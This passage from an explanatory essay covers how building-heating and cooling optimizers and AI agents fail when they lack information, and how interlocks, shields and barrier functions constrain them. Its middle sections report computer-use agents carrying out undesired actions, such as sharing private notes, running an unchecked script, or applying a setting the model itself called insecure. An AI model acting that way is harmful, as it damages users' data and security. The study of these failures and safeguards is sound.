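The next trial used true optimizers to run the heating. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods in the same occupied house, a detached 1920s building with a heat pump and electric backup heating. Each controller ran for about a month, MPC in early 2023 and RL in early 2025.

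Every hour, each controller planned the next 24 hours of heating. Its model represented the house with a single temperature that changes as heat leaks outdoors, flows to or from the building's mass, and arrives from the heating and the sun. The objective combined energy use, peak demand and departures from the temperatures the occupants had chosen: 18 °C from midnight to 6 a.m. and 20 °C for the rest of the day. The controller then sent the thermostat the temperature it had planned for the next hour.

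| | Thermostat alone | MPC | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days analyzed | 65 | 23 | 23 |
| Average indoor temperature | 19.9 °C | 19.1 °C | 18.3 °C |
| Predicted share of people dissatisfied | 7.3% | 9.9% | 13.5% |
| Energy saved, adjusted for outdoor temperature | – | 18.1% | 20.9% |
| Energy saved, adjusted for indoor temperature too | – | 11.3% | 8.0% |

The savings in the fourth row are uncertain, with 95% confidence intervals of about 4% to 31% for MPC and about 3% to 38% for RL. The last row excludes the energy saved by keeping the house cooler, and it suggests that more than half of RL's saving came from lower temperatures. The difference between the two methods is not statistically significant in either row.

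Mulayim and colleagues judged comfort acceptable under MPC. Under RL, the occupants reported discomfort three times, first on the second day, when the house had become cold. The RL controller had started with almost no weight on temperature because it learned its initial weights by imitating records of the ordinary thermostat. It raised that weight quickly during the first day and more slowly afterwards.

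The model included the house's temperature throughout, and a working sensor measured it, so a poor objective best explains the first report. The researchers' written objective was not obviously the problem. It priced each degree-hour of discomfort at $3 and each kilowatt-hour at $0.15, which makes one degree-hour worth 20 kWh, or roughly a quarter of the house's heating energy on a very cold day. But this price affected the RL controller's actions only by gradually changing the internal weights it used to plan, so for the first day or two the controller was in effect optimizing something else.

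### Two complaints at the chosen temperature

The other two reports, on February 13 and 15, are harder to explain. The thermostat setting and the measured indoor temperature were both 18 °C, which matched the occupants' stated preference for that time. They had asked for 18 °C only between midnight and 6 a.m., so both reports presumably concern the night. It was −11 °C outside on the first occasion and 0 °C on the second.

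Perhaps the schedule was wrong, and the occupants wanted a warmer house on those nights than they had said. The objective would then be at fault, even though the controller achieved it.

Perhaps air temperature was not enough to describe comfort. The researchers' formula for dissatisfaction also depends on clothing and activity, but they had to assume fixed values for these, so only temperature varied. Cold walls and drafts can also make a room at 18 °C feel colder, especially on a freezing night in an old house.

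Or perhaps the person who complained wasn't in a room at 18 °C. The controller's temperature sensor was in the duct that returns air from the house to the heat pump, so it measured mixed air from different rooms. It could give the same reading for a house at 18 °C throughout as for one with a living room at 20 °C and a bedroom at 16 °C. A complaint caused by such a difference between rooms would be a case of missing representation in the strict sense, but the published facts do not establish that this happened.

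The comparison with MPC adds a little evidence. Both controllers used the same duct sensor and the same kind of model, yet the house was cooler and predicted discomfort higher under RL. This suggests that the difference in average comfort came mainly from the objective and the way RL learned it. The comparison is imperfect because the two trials took place two years apart. It also does little to explain the two nighttime reports, which came when the RL controller was meeting its target.

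### A thermostat the model left out

The controllers planned with temperatures from a sensor in the duct, but the thermostat decided when to heat based on its own sensor, which was in a different place.

Suppose the duct sensor reads 19 °C and the controller plans to reach 19.5 °C in the next hour, so it sends 19.5 °C to the thermostat. If the air beside the thermostat is already at 19.6 °C, the thermostat does not run the heat pump, and the duct air stays near 19 °C. In the real house, the thermostat often stopped the heating early in this way. It also measured temperature in coarser steps and let the temperature drift a little before switching on or off.

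For MPC, this meant the heating did not always follow the plan. RL had a further problem because it kept adjusting its model using records that paired the heating it had planned with a temperature change that a different amount of heating had produced. During the month, the model's estimate of how much sunlight warms the house drifted below zero, as though sunshine cooled it. Mulayim and colleagues suggest this happened because planned and actual heating differed and because the house's operation varied too little for the controller to learn from.

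This could happen even when both sensors worked correctly. The controller had no model of the thermostat between it and the heat pump, and the researchers suggest adding one. They had chosen the duct sensor because it gave finer readings and a better picture of the whole house, but that choice made the controller's representation of the thermostat worse.

Failures in the measurement system or in the internet connection to outside services interrupted the RL trial five times, for about seven days in total. If a command never reaches the thermostat but the software records it as carried out, an RL controller will learn from an action that never happened, whereas MPC with a fixed model loses only that hour's control. Mulayim and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of controllers in a commercial test building, in which communication errors caused failures more often than the control methods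 did.

Before this trial, Mulayim and colleagues could find only four field tests of RL in homes, totaling 43 days. The longest ran for 30 days in a Swiss demonstration building and cut energy use by 26% to 32% without reducing comfort. Tests this short would not reveal problems that take a season to develop.

### Cooling plants with 24 constraints

Larger buildings often have a chiller plant, which produces cold water that air handlers use to cool and dry the air. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes trials that the AI company DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane ran on two such plants. One served several buildings on a university campus, and the other served a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Their RL controller used about 9% less energy than Trane's existing rules on the campus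 and 13% less in the complex.

The plant controller's world model was much more detailed than the one in the Indiana house. Engineers selected 50 measurements as inputs, and the controller could adjust 12 settings, including which machines were on. For each possible action, a set of neural networks predicted the plant's energy use and 24 other quantities that had to stay within limits.

Every five minutes, the controller considered about 100,000 combinations of settings. It discarded any that it predicted would break a limit, allowing a margin for its own uncertainty, and usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use. If no safe combination remained, control went back to the existing rules, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes.

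Luo and colleagues first considered adding the limits to the objective as penalties, because small violations were sometimes acceptable, but they found it "very hard to elicit specific penalty values". Instead, they discarded actions predicted to violate the limits and made manual adjustments where the predictions proved inadequate. In this case the model included the constraints, but it was hard to decide how much each one mattered.

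They report that the controller saved energy while satisfying the system's constraints. This is good evidence that an optimizer can work within limits that engineers have identified and sensors can measure, but not that it will respect limits they left out. For example, a maximum humidity in the clinic could be among the 24 constraints only if the building's data included a humidity reading there. Warmer water takes less energy to produce but removes less moisture from the air, so a strict enough limit on water temperature might protect the clinic even without that reading.

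The survey counts these trials as two live experiments, not a broad, lasting deployment. The researchers ran the new controller and the old rules on alternate days, which is a good way to compare energy use in similar weather. This design is less suited to detecting harm that builds up slowly, because the old rules ran every other day.

The objective also covered only the plant's own energy. Warmer water carries less cooling, so the air handlers' fans may have to move more air to keep the rooms comfortable. The fans would then use more electricity without affecting the controller's score.

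### Savings at the neighbors' expense

A controller that runs only part of a building can shift energy use to the rest of it. Khabbazi and Kircher (2026) work out how large this effect can be in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*. If an optimizer lets a meeting room cool down, heat flows in from the surrounding rooms, and the heaters there have to work harder to keep those rooms at the same temperature.

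The example is a simulated building with two zones. An optimizer controls Zone 1, a quarter of the floor area, while an ordinary controller keeps Zone 2 at a constant temperature. For each degree of temperature difference, 45 watts of heat flow between Zone 1 and the outdoors, and 90 watts flow between the two zones.

Suppose the optimizer keeps Zone 1 one degree cooler. The zone loses 45 watts less to the outdoors and gains 90 watts more from Zone 2, so its heating can drop by 135 watts. But Zone 2 then needs 90 watts more heating, so the building saves only 45 watts, a third of what Zone 1's meter would show.

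Khabbazi and Kircher simulated five very cold days with changing electricity prices and got nearly the same ratio:

| Heating cost over five days | Ordinary control | Optimizer in Zone 1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zone 1 | $10.17 | $8.34 | −$1.83 |
| Zone 2 | $30.49 | $31.70 | +$1.21 |
| Whole building | $40.66 | $40.04 | −$0.62 |

The optimizer appears to save 18%, but the building saves about 1.5%. If prices change slowly and are the same in both zones, the overestimate divided by the true saving equals the heat flow between the zones divided by the heat flow to the outdoors. In this example, that ratio is 90/45, or 200%. A room with no outside walls, roof or floor has no heat flow to the outdoors, so none of its apparent saving is real.

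Missing representation and an incomplete objective both contribute here. The optimizer's model includes the heat arriving from Zone 2 as a free input but has no variable for the energy Zone 2 uses to replace that heat, and the objective counts only the cost of heating Zone 1. The sensors and heaters work perfectly. As in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the optimizer improves its score by drawing on a resource it shares with something it doesn't track.

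In the simulation, the neighbors spend more on heating but stay warm, because their heater can always supply more heat. In a building like the residence in Crete, where some heaters may already have been too weak, a controller with no information about a neighbor's room could leave it too cold.

Real trials have rarely checked for this. Khabbazi and Kircher cite a review of 80 papers on field tests of advanced control in commercial buildings. In 34 of them, the researchers controlled a whole building. None of the other 46 explicitly accounted for heat from adjacent zones when reporting savings. Some of those 46 may have overstated their savings only slightly, since the error depends on the walls and on how far the temperatures changed. But the researchers left out the same heat that their controllers did, so their results could not have revealed the problem.

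Engineers had known for decades about heat exchange between a test area and the rest of the building. In the early 1990s, one group cooled the floors next to its test floor to limit this exchange, and in 2002 another extended its controller to the whole building for the same reason. Many later studies dropped such precautions.

Khabbazi and Kircher propose a correction that needs only the zones' temperatures, the prices, and estimates of how easily heat passes through the walls and is stored in the zones. Most buildings already measure zone temperatures. But applying the correction requires knowing which zones share a wall, and all four ontologies that Qiang and colleagues compared in Melbourne represent that information poorly.

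## Does supplying the missing information change what the system does?

The field trials leave many causes uncertain because the buildings, occupants and controllers all differed. A cleaner test is to add only the missing information and see whether the system behaves differently. Jung, whose census covered 37 real building models, also ran this kind of test on a language-model agent that answers questions about a simulated office.

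### More data, more answers

The agent runs on Qwen3.8, a 27-billion-parameter language model with downloadable weights. It can search the building model, run calculations on the recorded data, and either submit an answer or abstain and name the data it lacks. The office is a large simulated building in Tampa, Florida, so the correct answer to every question is known. Jung started with only the zone temperatures and added the other data in stages. The questions came from the same 76 levels as in the census.

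| Data available to the agent | Share of levels the data could answer | Share the agent answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Zone temperatures | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Temperature setpoints added | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Occupancy added | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Electricity meters, equipment power and lighting added | 0.64 | 0.62 |

The agent's accuracy on questions it had the data for stayed between 92% and 98%, so nearly all the improvement came from the added data. Giving a fixed answer to each type of question would have scored only 33% at the last stage, so guessing doesn't explain the result.

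These questions were easier than the ones a building operator might ask, because each specified the units, the time period and the form of the answer. The result also depends on the model. On a smaller set of 66 questions with the same data, Qwen3.8 scored 98.5% and another current model scored 88%. An older model got four right, and two other models scored zero because they almost never used the tool for submitting answers.

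Jung also asked 331 questions that the available data could not settle. The agent abstained on 318, each time correctly naming something it lacked, and five runs ended without an answer. The other eight questions asked for a setpoint in effect at some past time, but the agent had only temperatures. The building model stored a design value for each setpoint, and the agent gave that value as its answer, which was correct in four of the eight cases. An empty field would probably have led it to abstain, so the extra information did some harm. The temperature limits typed into the New York office's program carry a similar risk.

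### Two faults that look alike

The agent did much worse when Jung asked it to name the cause of a fault. The test used two pairs of faults. In the first pair, a zone's temperature and setpoint shift by 1 °C, either because the thermostat is off by a degree or because someone changed the schedule. Only the scheduled setpoint distinguishes the two causes. In the second pair, a temperature reading rises because the sensor has drifted or because equipment in the zone gives off more heat. The damper position distinguishes these causes, because the damper opens to let in more cool air only if the room is really warmer.

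Each question listed both possible causes. The agent faced each of the four faults 20 times without the deciding data and 20 times with it. Without the data it should have abstained, but it named a cause in 48 of 80 runs. With the data, it named the true cause in 33 of 80 runs and the wrong one in 19, abstained in 24, and gave no answer in four. Choosing between the two causes at random would have been right in about 40 runs. A fixed rule that checked only whether the deciding quantity had changed identified the true cause of all four faults.

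In the first pair, the agent tended to blame the thermostat whether or not it had the schedule. It correctly identified the schedule change in nine of 20 runs with the schedule and nine of 20 without it. In the second pair, the number of correct answers rose from two to seven out of 40 when the agent had the damper data, a difference that could easily be chance. When the agent abstained on this pair, it nearly always asked for a second temperature reading, although it had been told in the question that the thermostat's own reading was not in the data.

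The wording of the question also mattered. In an earlier run without that explanation, the damper data raised the number of correct answers about the extra heat from 1 to 11 out of 20. So the agent could use the data, but not reliably.

This result comes from one fairly small model tested on four faults in one building, and a stronger model might do much better. Extra training can also help. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which it raised a version of GPT-3.5 from 29.5% to nearly 100% accuracy on a standard test of air-handler faults. The training worked on air handlers the model had not seen, but other kinds of equipment needed separate training.

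Jung also did not let the agent operate any equipment, so its answers to questions don't show how well it would control a room. An agent that reports a room's temperature perfectly may still choose a bad setpoint, and a thermostat can keep a room comfortable without being able to identify a fault.

### The same information at a different price

The opposite experiment keeps the information the same and changes the objective. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues, 2026) does this with a simulated 192 m² house in Brussels that has underfloor heating from a heat pump. Its MPC and RL controllers all receive the indoor temperature and the permitted range, including how the range will change over the coming hours.

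In the "soft" version, a controller minimizes energy use plus a weight times the degree-hours outside the permitted range. In the "hard" version, it minimizes energy use subject to staying within the range. Liebeskind and colleagues tried twelve weights from 0.02 to 2 with MPC and two RL methods.

With the paper's definitions and this floor area, a discomfort weight of w makes one degree-hour of discomfort count as much as 4w kWh of electricity. At a weight of 0.07, or 0.28 kWh per degree-hour, the MPC controller left the heat pump off. Leaving it off produced about 2,390 degree-hours of discomfort over a two-week test, an average of 7 °C outside the range. The model could predict the cold, but at that weight the reduction in discomfort did not justify the electricity needed for heating. At the next weight tested, equivalent to 0.43 kWh per degree-hour, the controller began to heat.

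The price may not fully explain the switch. The MPC controller planned only 24 hours ahead and gave no value to heat left in the house after that, which made heating look less worthwhile. The RL controllers started heating at lower weights.

At higher weights, all the controllers kept the house much closer to the range:

| Controller | Electricity (kWh/m²) | Degree-hours outside the range |
|---|---|---|
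| Ordinary heating controller | 2.50 | 59.1 |
| MPC, soft, weight 2 | 2.16 | 6.5 |
| MPC, hard | 2.30 | 4.3 |
| RL, soft, weight 2 | 2.11 | 13.1 |
| RL, hard | 2.81 | 7.5 |

The table shows averages over three two-week tests for only one of the two RL methods, but the other had similar results. At a weight of 2, the three methods used nearly the same amount of energy. Switching from soft to hard raised energy use by 7% for MPC and about 30% for RL, so the form of the objective mattered more than the choice of algorithm.

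Even the controllers with hard limits broke them. A test could start with the house outside the permitted range, and the house had no cooling, so no plan could satisfy the limits at every moment. In practice, both methods applied a very large penalty for breaking a hard limit instead of ruling it out.

Information still made some difference. The ordinary controller had no forecast of the permitted range, so it could not heat the house before the range narrowed. Half of the discomfort it produced came within two hours of a change in the range. MPC also had estimates of the floor and wall temperatures, which the RL controllers lacked, and it produced about half as much discomfort as they did at a weight of 2. The algorithms differed too, so these comparisons are only suggestive. The results also come from a single simulated house with perfect weather forecasts.

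### What a language model knows about a building

An engineer has to write every variable into an ordinary controller's model, but a language model already has general knowledge about rooms and equipment. If its instructions mention an isolation room for airborne infections, it can probably work out that air should flow in from the corridor. It can't work this out from the label "Room", and it can't learn from general knowledge that this particular room can take at most 250 L/s of supply air. Wu and Gong's office assistants likewise needed both the company's rules and facts about particular files and people.

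General knowledge helps a language model interpret building data, such as by guessing what "AHU1_SAT" means. Neubauer and colleagues recommend trials of language models for cleaning up point names, but they found much less support for letting the models run equipment. Of 66 studies published from 2023 to March 2026, only four included evidence from a pilot, and none reported sustained use in a working building.

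*Office-in-the-Loop* (Sawada, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the few real trials. A language model that also accepts images chose temperature setpoints in a working office, using sensor readings, past data and workers' comments about how warm they felt. Compared with normal operation, energy use fell by up to 47.9% and comfort improved by up to 26.4%. The comments supplied information that thermometers don't record, and similar comments might have helped with the nighttime complaints in the Indiana house. But these figures are for the whole system and don't isolate the effect of the comments.

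*ThermoLLM* (Bhatt, Lin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing the value of local information. Every 15 minutes, its controller gives a language model the current readings, the last ten steps of history, and a description of each zone's sensors and equipment from a Brick model. The language model chooses setpoints for the five zones of a simulated office. The paper compares this controller with DARLIN, an earlier one that gives a language model summaries of relevant passages from 5,092 research papers. Both used the same language model.

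ThermoLLM had fewer comfort violations than DARLIN in all six one-week tests and used less energy in four. In Chicago in January, the building was outside the comfort range for 5.4% of occupied time with ThermoLLM and 12.9% with DARLIN. This fits the idea that facts about one building help more than general advice about buildings. But DARLIN's instructions already described the building's layout in prose, and Bhatt and colleagues did not run their controller without the Brick description. The advantage may come from the recent history, the way the description was organized, or leaving out the research summaries.

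Extra information sometimes did not help or made performance worse. Bhatt and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a language-model controller did worse when expert examples were added to its own recent history. They also note that thermal images of the office did not significantly improve the results in the trial by Sawada and colleagues.

None of ThermoLLM's listed inputs measures fresh air, and its comfort score varied only with temperature and the clothing assumed for each season. The language model surely has general knowledge that people need fresh air, but the results don't show whether that knowledge affected any of its choices.

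### Agents with the relevant facts on the screen

Computer-use agents operate a desktop computer by looking at the screen and controlling the mouse and keyboard. They often have the relevant context in view, so researchers can test whether they act on it.

*Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 90 tasks. In 30 of them, the instruction sounds harmless but the materials contain a problem. For example, a user asks the agent to share agenda notes with colleagues, but the file also contains private notes. On average, the agents tried to go ahead in 81.1% of these tasks and completed the undesired action in 52.5%.

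Another 30 tasks leave out a detail. In one, the user asks the agent to run a script that tidies a folder, but the folder contains two scripts and one of them deletes everything. Agents often guessed from the file names, although they could have opened the scripts. They acted on such guesses, or took similar shortcuts, in 74.0% of the ambiguous tasks.

Shayegani and colleagues then gave the agents a general instruction to pause before each step and consider the context, but no new facts about the tasks. Across all 90 tasks, this cut the rate of undesired attempts from 63.3% to 21.1% for Claude Opus 4 and from 84.4% to 44.4% for GPT-4.1. Many of the failures therefore happened because the agents didn't use information they already had or could easily have found.

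In one run, a user asked o4-mini to protect confidential files with a setting that would let anyone on the computer read and change them. The model wrote that the setting was insecure and named a safer one, then applied the insecure one. It had explicitly represented the danger, so the remaining problem was how much weight it gave the user's request.

These percentages are a poor guide to ordinary use, because the researchers refined the tasks until they reliably caused failures. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

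Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, wrote 300 tasks in which the instructions are harmless and the danger appears only in the context or the outcome. Claude 4.5 Sonnet caused harm in at least one of three attempts on 73.0% of them. It did so far less often when the instruction stated the harmful aim. This suggests that where a fact appears affects what the model does, although an openly harmful request also reveals the user's intentions.

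Another test used a system in which GPT-5 split each task into pieces and Claude carried them out. The rate of harm rose to 92.7%, and it was still about 91% when Claude did both jobs. Each piece revealed less about the purpose of the whole task, and Claude could not work out the original request even from all the pieces together. Lost information is a plausible explanation for the increase, but the split system also had up to 25 steps per task, compared with 15 for Claude alone. Some of the increase may come from the extra steps.

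Even perfect predictions may not help an agent. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, gave agents an exact copy of their environment in which to try out actions before taking them. The tasks included crossing a frozen lake without falling in and pushing boxes into place. Most of the nine models did worse on average with the copy available. Some hardly used it, while others tested unhelpful actions or misread the results. Only the GPT-5 models avoided the decline, so stronger models may make better use of the predictions. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) reports that a world model also adds little for agents that already have tutorials.

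### Necessary, but not sufficient

Without the scheduled setpoint, Jung's agent could identify a schedule change only by luck. It needed the missing data for a reliable diagnosis, but it could have avoided a wrong one by abstaining. Abstaining is acceptable for both faults, just as 200 L/s is safe in both the clinic's office and its isolation room. But no airflow is safe in both the isolation room and the laboratory, so a controller that can't tell those two rooms apart needs the missing information for safety as well as for good performance.

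Whether the information is enough depends on how the system uses it. Suppose an engineer gives the meeting-room controller a working carbon dioxide sensor and a correct model of how airflow affects the reading. The controller still has to supply at least 300 L/s for cooling, and 40 people still need 400 L/s of fresh air. Suppose also that the fan draws 1 kW at 400 L/s and the objective includes a penalty for each ppm of carbon dioxide above the outdoor level.

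At 300 L/s, one more liter per second takes about 4.2 watts of fan power and lowers carbon dioxide by about 2.2 ppm. If the objective's weight on carbon dioxide is below 1.9 watts per ppm, the controller will stay at 300 L/s even with the new sensor. At 400 L/s, another liter per second takes 7.5 watts and lowers carbon dioxide by only 1.25 ppm, so the controller will supply enough air for everyone only if the weight is at least 6 watts per ppm. With a weight between 1.9 and 6, the room gets fresher air than before but still not enough.

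## Can limits outside the optimizer keep the constraint?

An engineer who can't find the right weight for carbon dioxide can leave the objective unchanged and program the room's local controller to ignore any request below 400 L/s. Engineers call this an interlock, a device or rule that blocks an action no matter what the optimizer requests.

### Freeze protection

In winter, an air handler may draw in outdoor air cold enough to freeze the water in its coils and burst them. OpenModelica's *Freeze protection sequence for single zone air handling unit* (2021) describes a defense based on ASHRAE's Guideline 36. It relies mainly on the temperature of the supply air:

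| Supply air temperature | Response |
|---|---|
| Below 4 °C for 5 minutes | Reduce outdoor air to the minimum and heat the supply air to at least 6 °C |
| Below 3 °C for 5 minutes | Shut off outdoor air for an hour and raise an alarm |
| Below 3 °C for 15 minutes, or below 1 °C for 5 minutes | Stop the fans, shut off outdoor air, and run water through the cooling coil until an operator resets the unit |

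This works with any supervisory controller, including one with no variable for ice, as long as the sensor and the dampers work.

The second response breaks a different constraint by leaving the people in the room without fresh air for an hour. If the meeting room holds 300 m³ of air and none leaks in, 40 people raise the carbon dioxide level by 2,400 ppm in that time. The designers of the sequence knew about this, since they included the loss of minimum ventilation in the alarm message. They treated burst coils as worse than an hour of stale air, probably rightly. But the device responds the same way whether the room is full or empty, because it doesn't measure occupancy.

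### Whose command wins

Several programs and people may send commands to the same damper. BACnet provides 16 slots for these commands. OPC Foundation's *Terms used from BACnet standard* ranks the slots from 1, the highest, for manual life-safety commands, to 16. The equipment follows the command in the highest-ranked slot that contains a value and uses a default if all are empty. According to Beckhoff's *Command prioritization*, a command sent without a priority goes into slot 16. If freeze protection writes to slot 5 and an optimizer to slot 14, the optimizer's command has no effect until freeze protection empties its slot.

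*Quiver* (2016), a system for control experiments in a university building, worked under this scheme. The university's facilities managers gave it one fixed priority level, and it had to release control after each experiment. A similar ranking could have preserved the manual change that the controller reversed in the New York office, if that change had been given a higher priority than the controller's commands.

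Priorities depend on who sends a command, not on whether its value is sensible. A command also stays in its slot until something removes it, so a controller that crashes can leave its last setpoint in force. VOLTTRON is an open-source platform for controlling buildings, and its *Actuator Agent* addresses this problem with a heartbeat signal that alternates between 1 and 0. If the signal stops, the equipment should ideally cancel the platform's commands and return to normal operation.

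Other safeguards check the value itself. *Why has advanced commercial HVAC control not yet achieved its promise?* (2024) describes a trial of MPC on two floors of an office building at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. A watchdog program screened every setpoint before the rooftop units received it. Over 31 days, the controller cut the units' energy use by an estimated 40% with similar thermal comfort, so the safeguard evidently still allowed large savings.

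### DeepMind's safety layers

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes eight safeguards around a system that DeepMind and Google built to cool data centers. Every five minutes, the system uses thousands of sensor readings to predict the effects of possible actions. It discards actions it has low confidence in and checks its choice against limits the data center's operators set. When the command reaches the data center, the local control system checks it again against its own limits.

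The remaining safeguards operate while the equipment runs. The cloud software and the data center stay in constant communication, and a monitor checks for violations. If one occurs, the equipment automatically moves to a neutral state without sudden changes. Conventional rules serve as a backup, and operators can override the AI at any time. Gamble and Gao also restricted the system to a narrower operating range than it could have used. This reduced the savings somewhat, but they still averaged about 30%.

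The local check, the monitor and the backup rules can protect something that the optimizer doesn't represent. The confidence filter can't, because it applies only to what the neural networks predict. The networks may predict an action's energy use with high confidence even though the action harms something they have no output for.

Gamble and Gao do not report how often each safeguard intervened, so their account is better evidence of careful design than of how much each safeguard contributed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* does not count the system as confirmed RL without a public primary source showing that it is. Whether the system uses RL hardly matters for the outer safeguards, since they would also work with another kind of optimizer.

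In the later trials on Trane's cooling plants, Luo and colleagues separated limits on commands from limits on sensor readings. The RL controller could guarantee the 59 command limits, such as a range of 40 to 52 °F (4.4 to 11.1 °C) for a chiller's water temperature setpoint, by never sending a value outside them. It could only predict whether it would meet the 24 sensor limits, because weather and equipment also affect the readings. If it broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount, control returned automatically to Trane's old rules until an operator flipped a switch.

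### Shields

Limiting each command separately can fail when danger builds up over several steps. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a general method for planning ahead, using a program called a shield. The shield allows an action only if it can still keep the system safe afterward. It can either give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or replace the learner's choice when that choice is unsafe.

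One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 liters and must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 liters per second, and people draw off 0 to 1. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. The learner tries to save heating energy, which depends on the water level in a way that isn't known in advance.

The shield stops the learner from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 liters. Three seconds at 2 liters per second add 6 liters, so a tank at 93 reaches 99 at most, while a tank at 94 could reach 100.

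To find such rules automatically, the method treats control as a game against the environment, which may do anything a simplified description allows. It identifies every state from which the environment could force a violation, then blocks actions that might lead to those states. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that, given the description, the shield never blocks an action it could safely have allowed. The description covers water flowing in and out but not the heater, so a shield can be much simpler than the system it protects.

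The guarantee holds only if the description is correct. If the valve could let in 3 liters per second, opening it at 93 liters could bring the total to 102, and the tank would overflow even though the shield was running as designed.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the description easier to obtain. In its simulated grid worlds, one command generates the model that the shield needs, without the user having to write or inspect it. But the simulator's code already contains the lava and the rules of movement, and a real clinic doesn't come with such code. Even in the simulator, the user still has to name lava as the thing to avoid.

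Shielding also doesn't ensure that the learner avoids unsafe actions on its own. If the learner receives the ordinary reward after the shield replaces its choice, choosing unsafe actions may remain part of its best strategy. Alshiekh and colleagues note that even punishing these choices doesn't guarantee that the learner will stop making them, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

### Control barrier functions

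For quantities that change continuously, engineers can use a control barrier function, a number h(x) that is zero or positive whenever the state x is safe. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, require that in every state some available action satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x)),

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The system may approach the edge of the safe set, but it must slow down as it gets closer, and at the edge h may not fall at all.

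In the meeting room, let h be 500 ppm minus the excess of carbon dioxide over the outdoor level, and let α(h) be one tenth of h per minute. The excess may then rise each minute by at most a tenth of the remaining distance to 500 ppm. With 40 people in a 300 m³ room, this requires the following airflows:

| CO₂ above outdoor level (ppm) | Fastest permitted rise (ppm per minute) | Minimum airflow (L/s) |
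|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 0 |
| 250 | 25 | 300 |
| 400 | 10 | 375 |
| 500 | 0 | 400 |

A filter between the optimizer and the damper makes the smallest change to the requested airflow that satisfies the condition. If the optimizer keeps requesting 300 L/s, the filter does nothing until the excess reaches 250 ppm, then gradually raises the airflow to 400 L/s.

Ames and colleagues prove that, under mild technical assumptions, a controller that always meets the condition never leaves the safe set. If noise or modeling errors push the system out anyway, the controller drives it back by continuing to meet the condition. Conversely, if some controller can keep the system inside a closed and bounded safe set, then h satisfies the condition there for some α, so the condition isn't needlessly strict.

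The optimizer needs no variable for carbon dioxide, but the filter needs the current level, the rate at which people add to it, and the room's volume. The equipment must also be powerful enough. If the fan can deliver only 350 L/s, no filter can keep a room of 40 people below 500 ppm indefinitely.

Measurement errors weaken the guarantee. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) modifies the condition to allow for errors up to a known bound. If the meeting room's sensor may be wrong by up to 50 ppm, a simple way to do this is to keep its reading below 450 ppm. With an accurate sensor, that takes 444 L/s in a long meeting, which uses 37% more fan power than 400 L/s. A related method in *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) guarantees that the system stays within the original safe set when errors are small, but only within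 a larger set when errors are larger.

A poor model can make a filter useless. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a filter that used a learned model of each simulated machine. The filter gave a drone effective altitude protection throughout training. It was also installed on two running robots, but it never enforced their speed limit because the model's errors were too large.

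### Changing the surroundings

People can make an action harmless instead of blocking it. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) call this environment shaping in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*. In their example, a robot pushes a box along the quickest route and dirties a rug that its model leaves out. A helper who knows about the rug can cover it with a protective sheet, so the robot can follow the same route without dirtying the rug.

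Their algorithm alternates between the robot and the helper:

1. The robot plans its task and shows the helper some sample routes.
2. The helper estimates the side effects. If they exceed what the helper will tolerate, the helper picks the change to the surroundings with the largest benefit after subtracting its cost.
3. The robot plans again. If the change would slow its task by more than an agreed amount, the helper undoes it.
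4. They repeat this until the side effects are tolerable, no untested change remains, or no change is worth its cost.

The algorithm keeps the best arrangement it finds, so it never ends with more side effects than it started with. It may still not reach the helper's target.

In one simulated test, the robot's state recorded only its position and whether it was pushing the box. The helper could choose from 24 changes, such as covering or removing the rug and moving a vase into a corner. After seeing at most five sample routes, the helper found a change that prevented the side effects without altering the robot's plan. Shaping also worked when the robot could not reach its goal without causing a side effect.

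The second test involved a simulated car that could damage itself or jolt its passengers by driving fast over potholes. The car's state contained only its location. Ten sample routes were enough to eliminate these side effects when the helper could try every available change. A helper who could try only four changes only reduced them.

In both tests, Saisubramanian and colleagues also had a person approve or reject the agent's actions so that it could learn to avoid the bad ones. This failed, partly because the agent's state lacked the features that distinguished harmful actions from harmless ones. They therefore list a sufficiently rich state representation as a requirement for learning from feedback, but not for shaping.

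That is clearly true of the sheet over the rug, but some other changes on their list depend on what the agent represents. A barrier around the rug changes the robot's route only if the barrier appears on its map, and a lower speed limit protects the car only if its planner accounts for the limit. Saisubramanian and colleagues handle this by assuming that the agent and the helper share a description of the surroundings.

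Shaping could also help the clinic whose database labels every room "Room". If a stronger exhaust fan removed slightly more than 400 L/s from the isolation room, any supply from 300 to 400 L/s would be safe in the office, the isolation room and the laboratory. An engineer could then impose that range on every "Room" without adding any information to the controller.

The controller would have no more information about infections than before, but the engineer would need to know which room held infectious patients and how air moves through it. Saisubramanian and colleagues likewise give their helper a model of the side effects and a list of possible changes. If nobody had thought about the rug, the list would not include a sheet. They restrict the method to side effects that are undesirable but not safety-critical, and warn that a permanent change may create new side effects when the agent takes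 on other tasks.

### Limits that don't fit the situation

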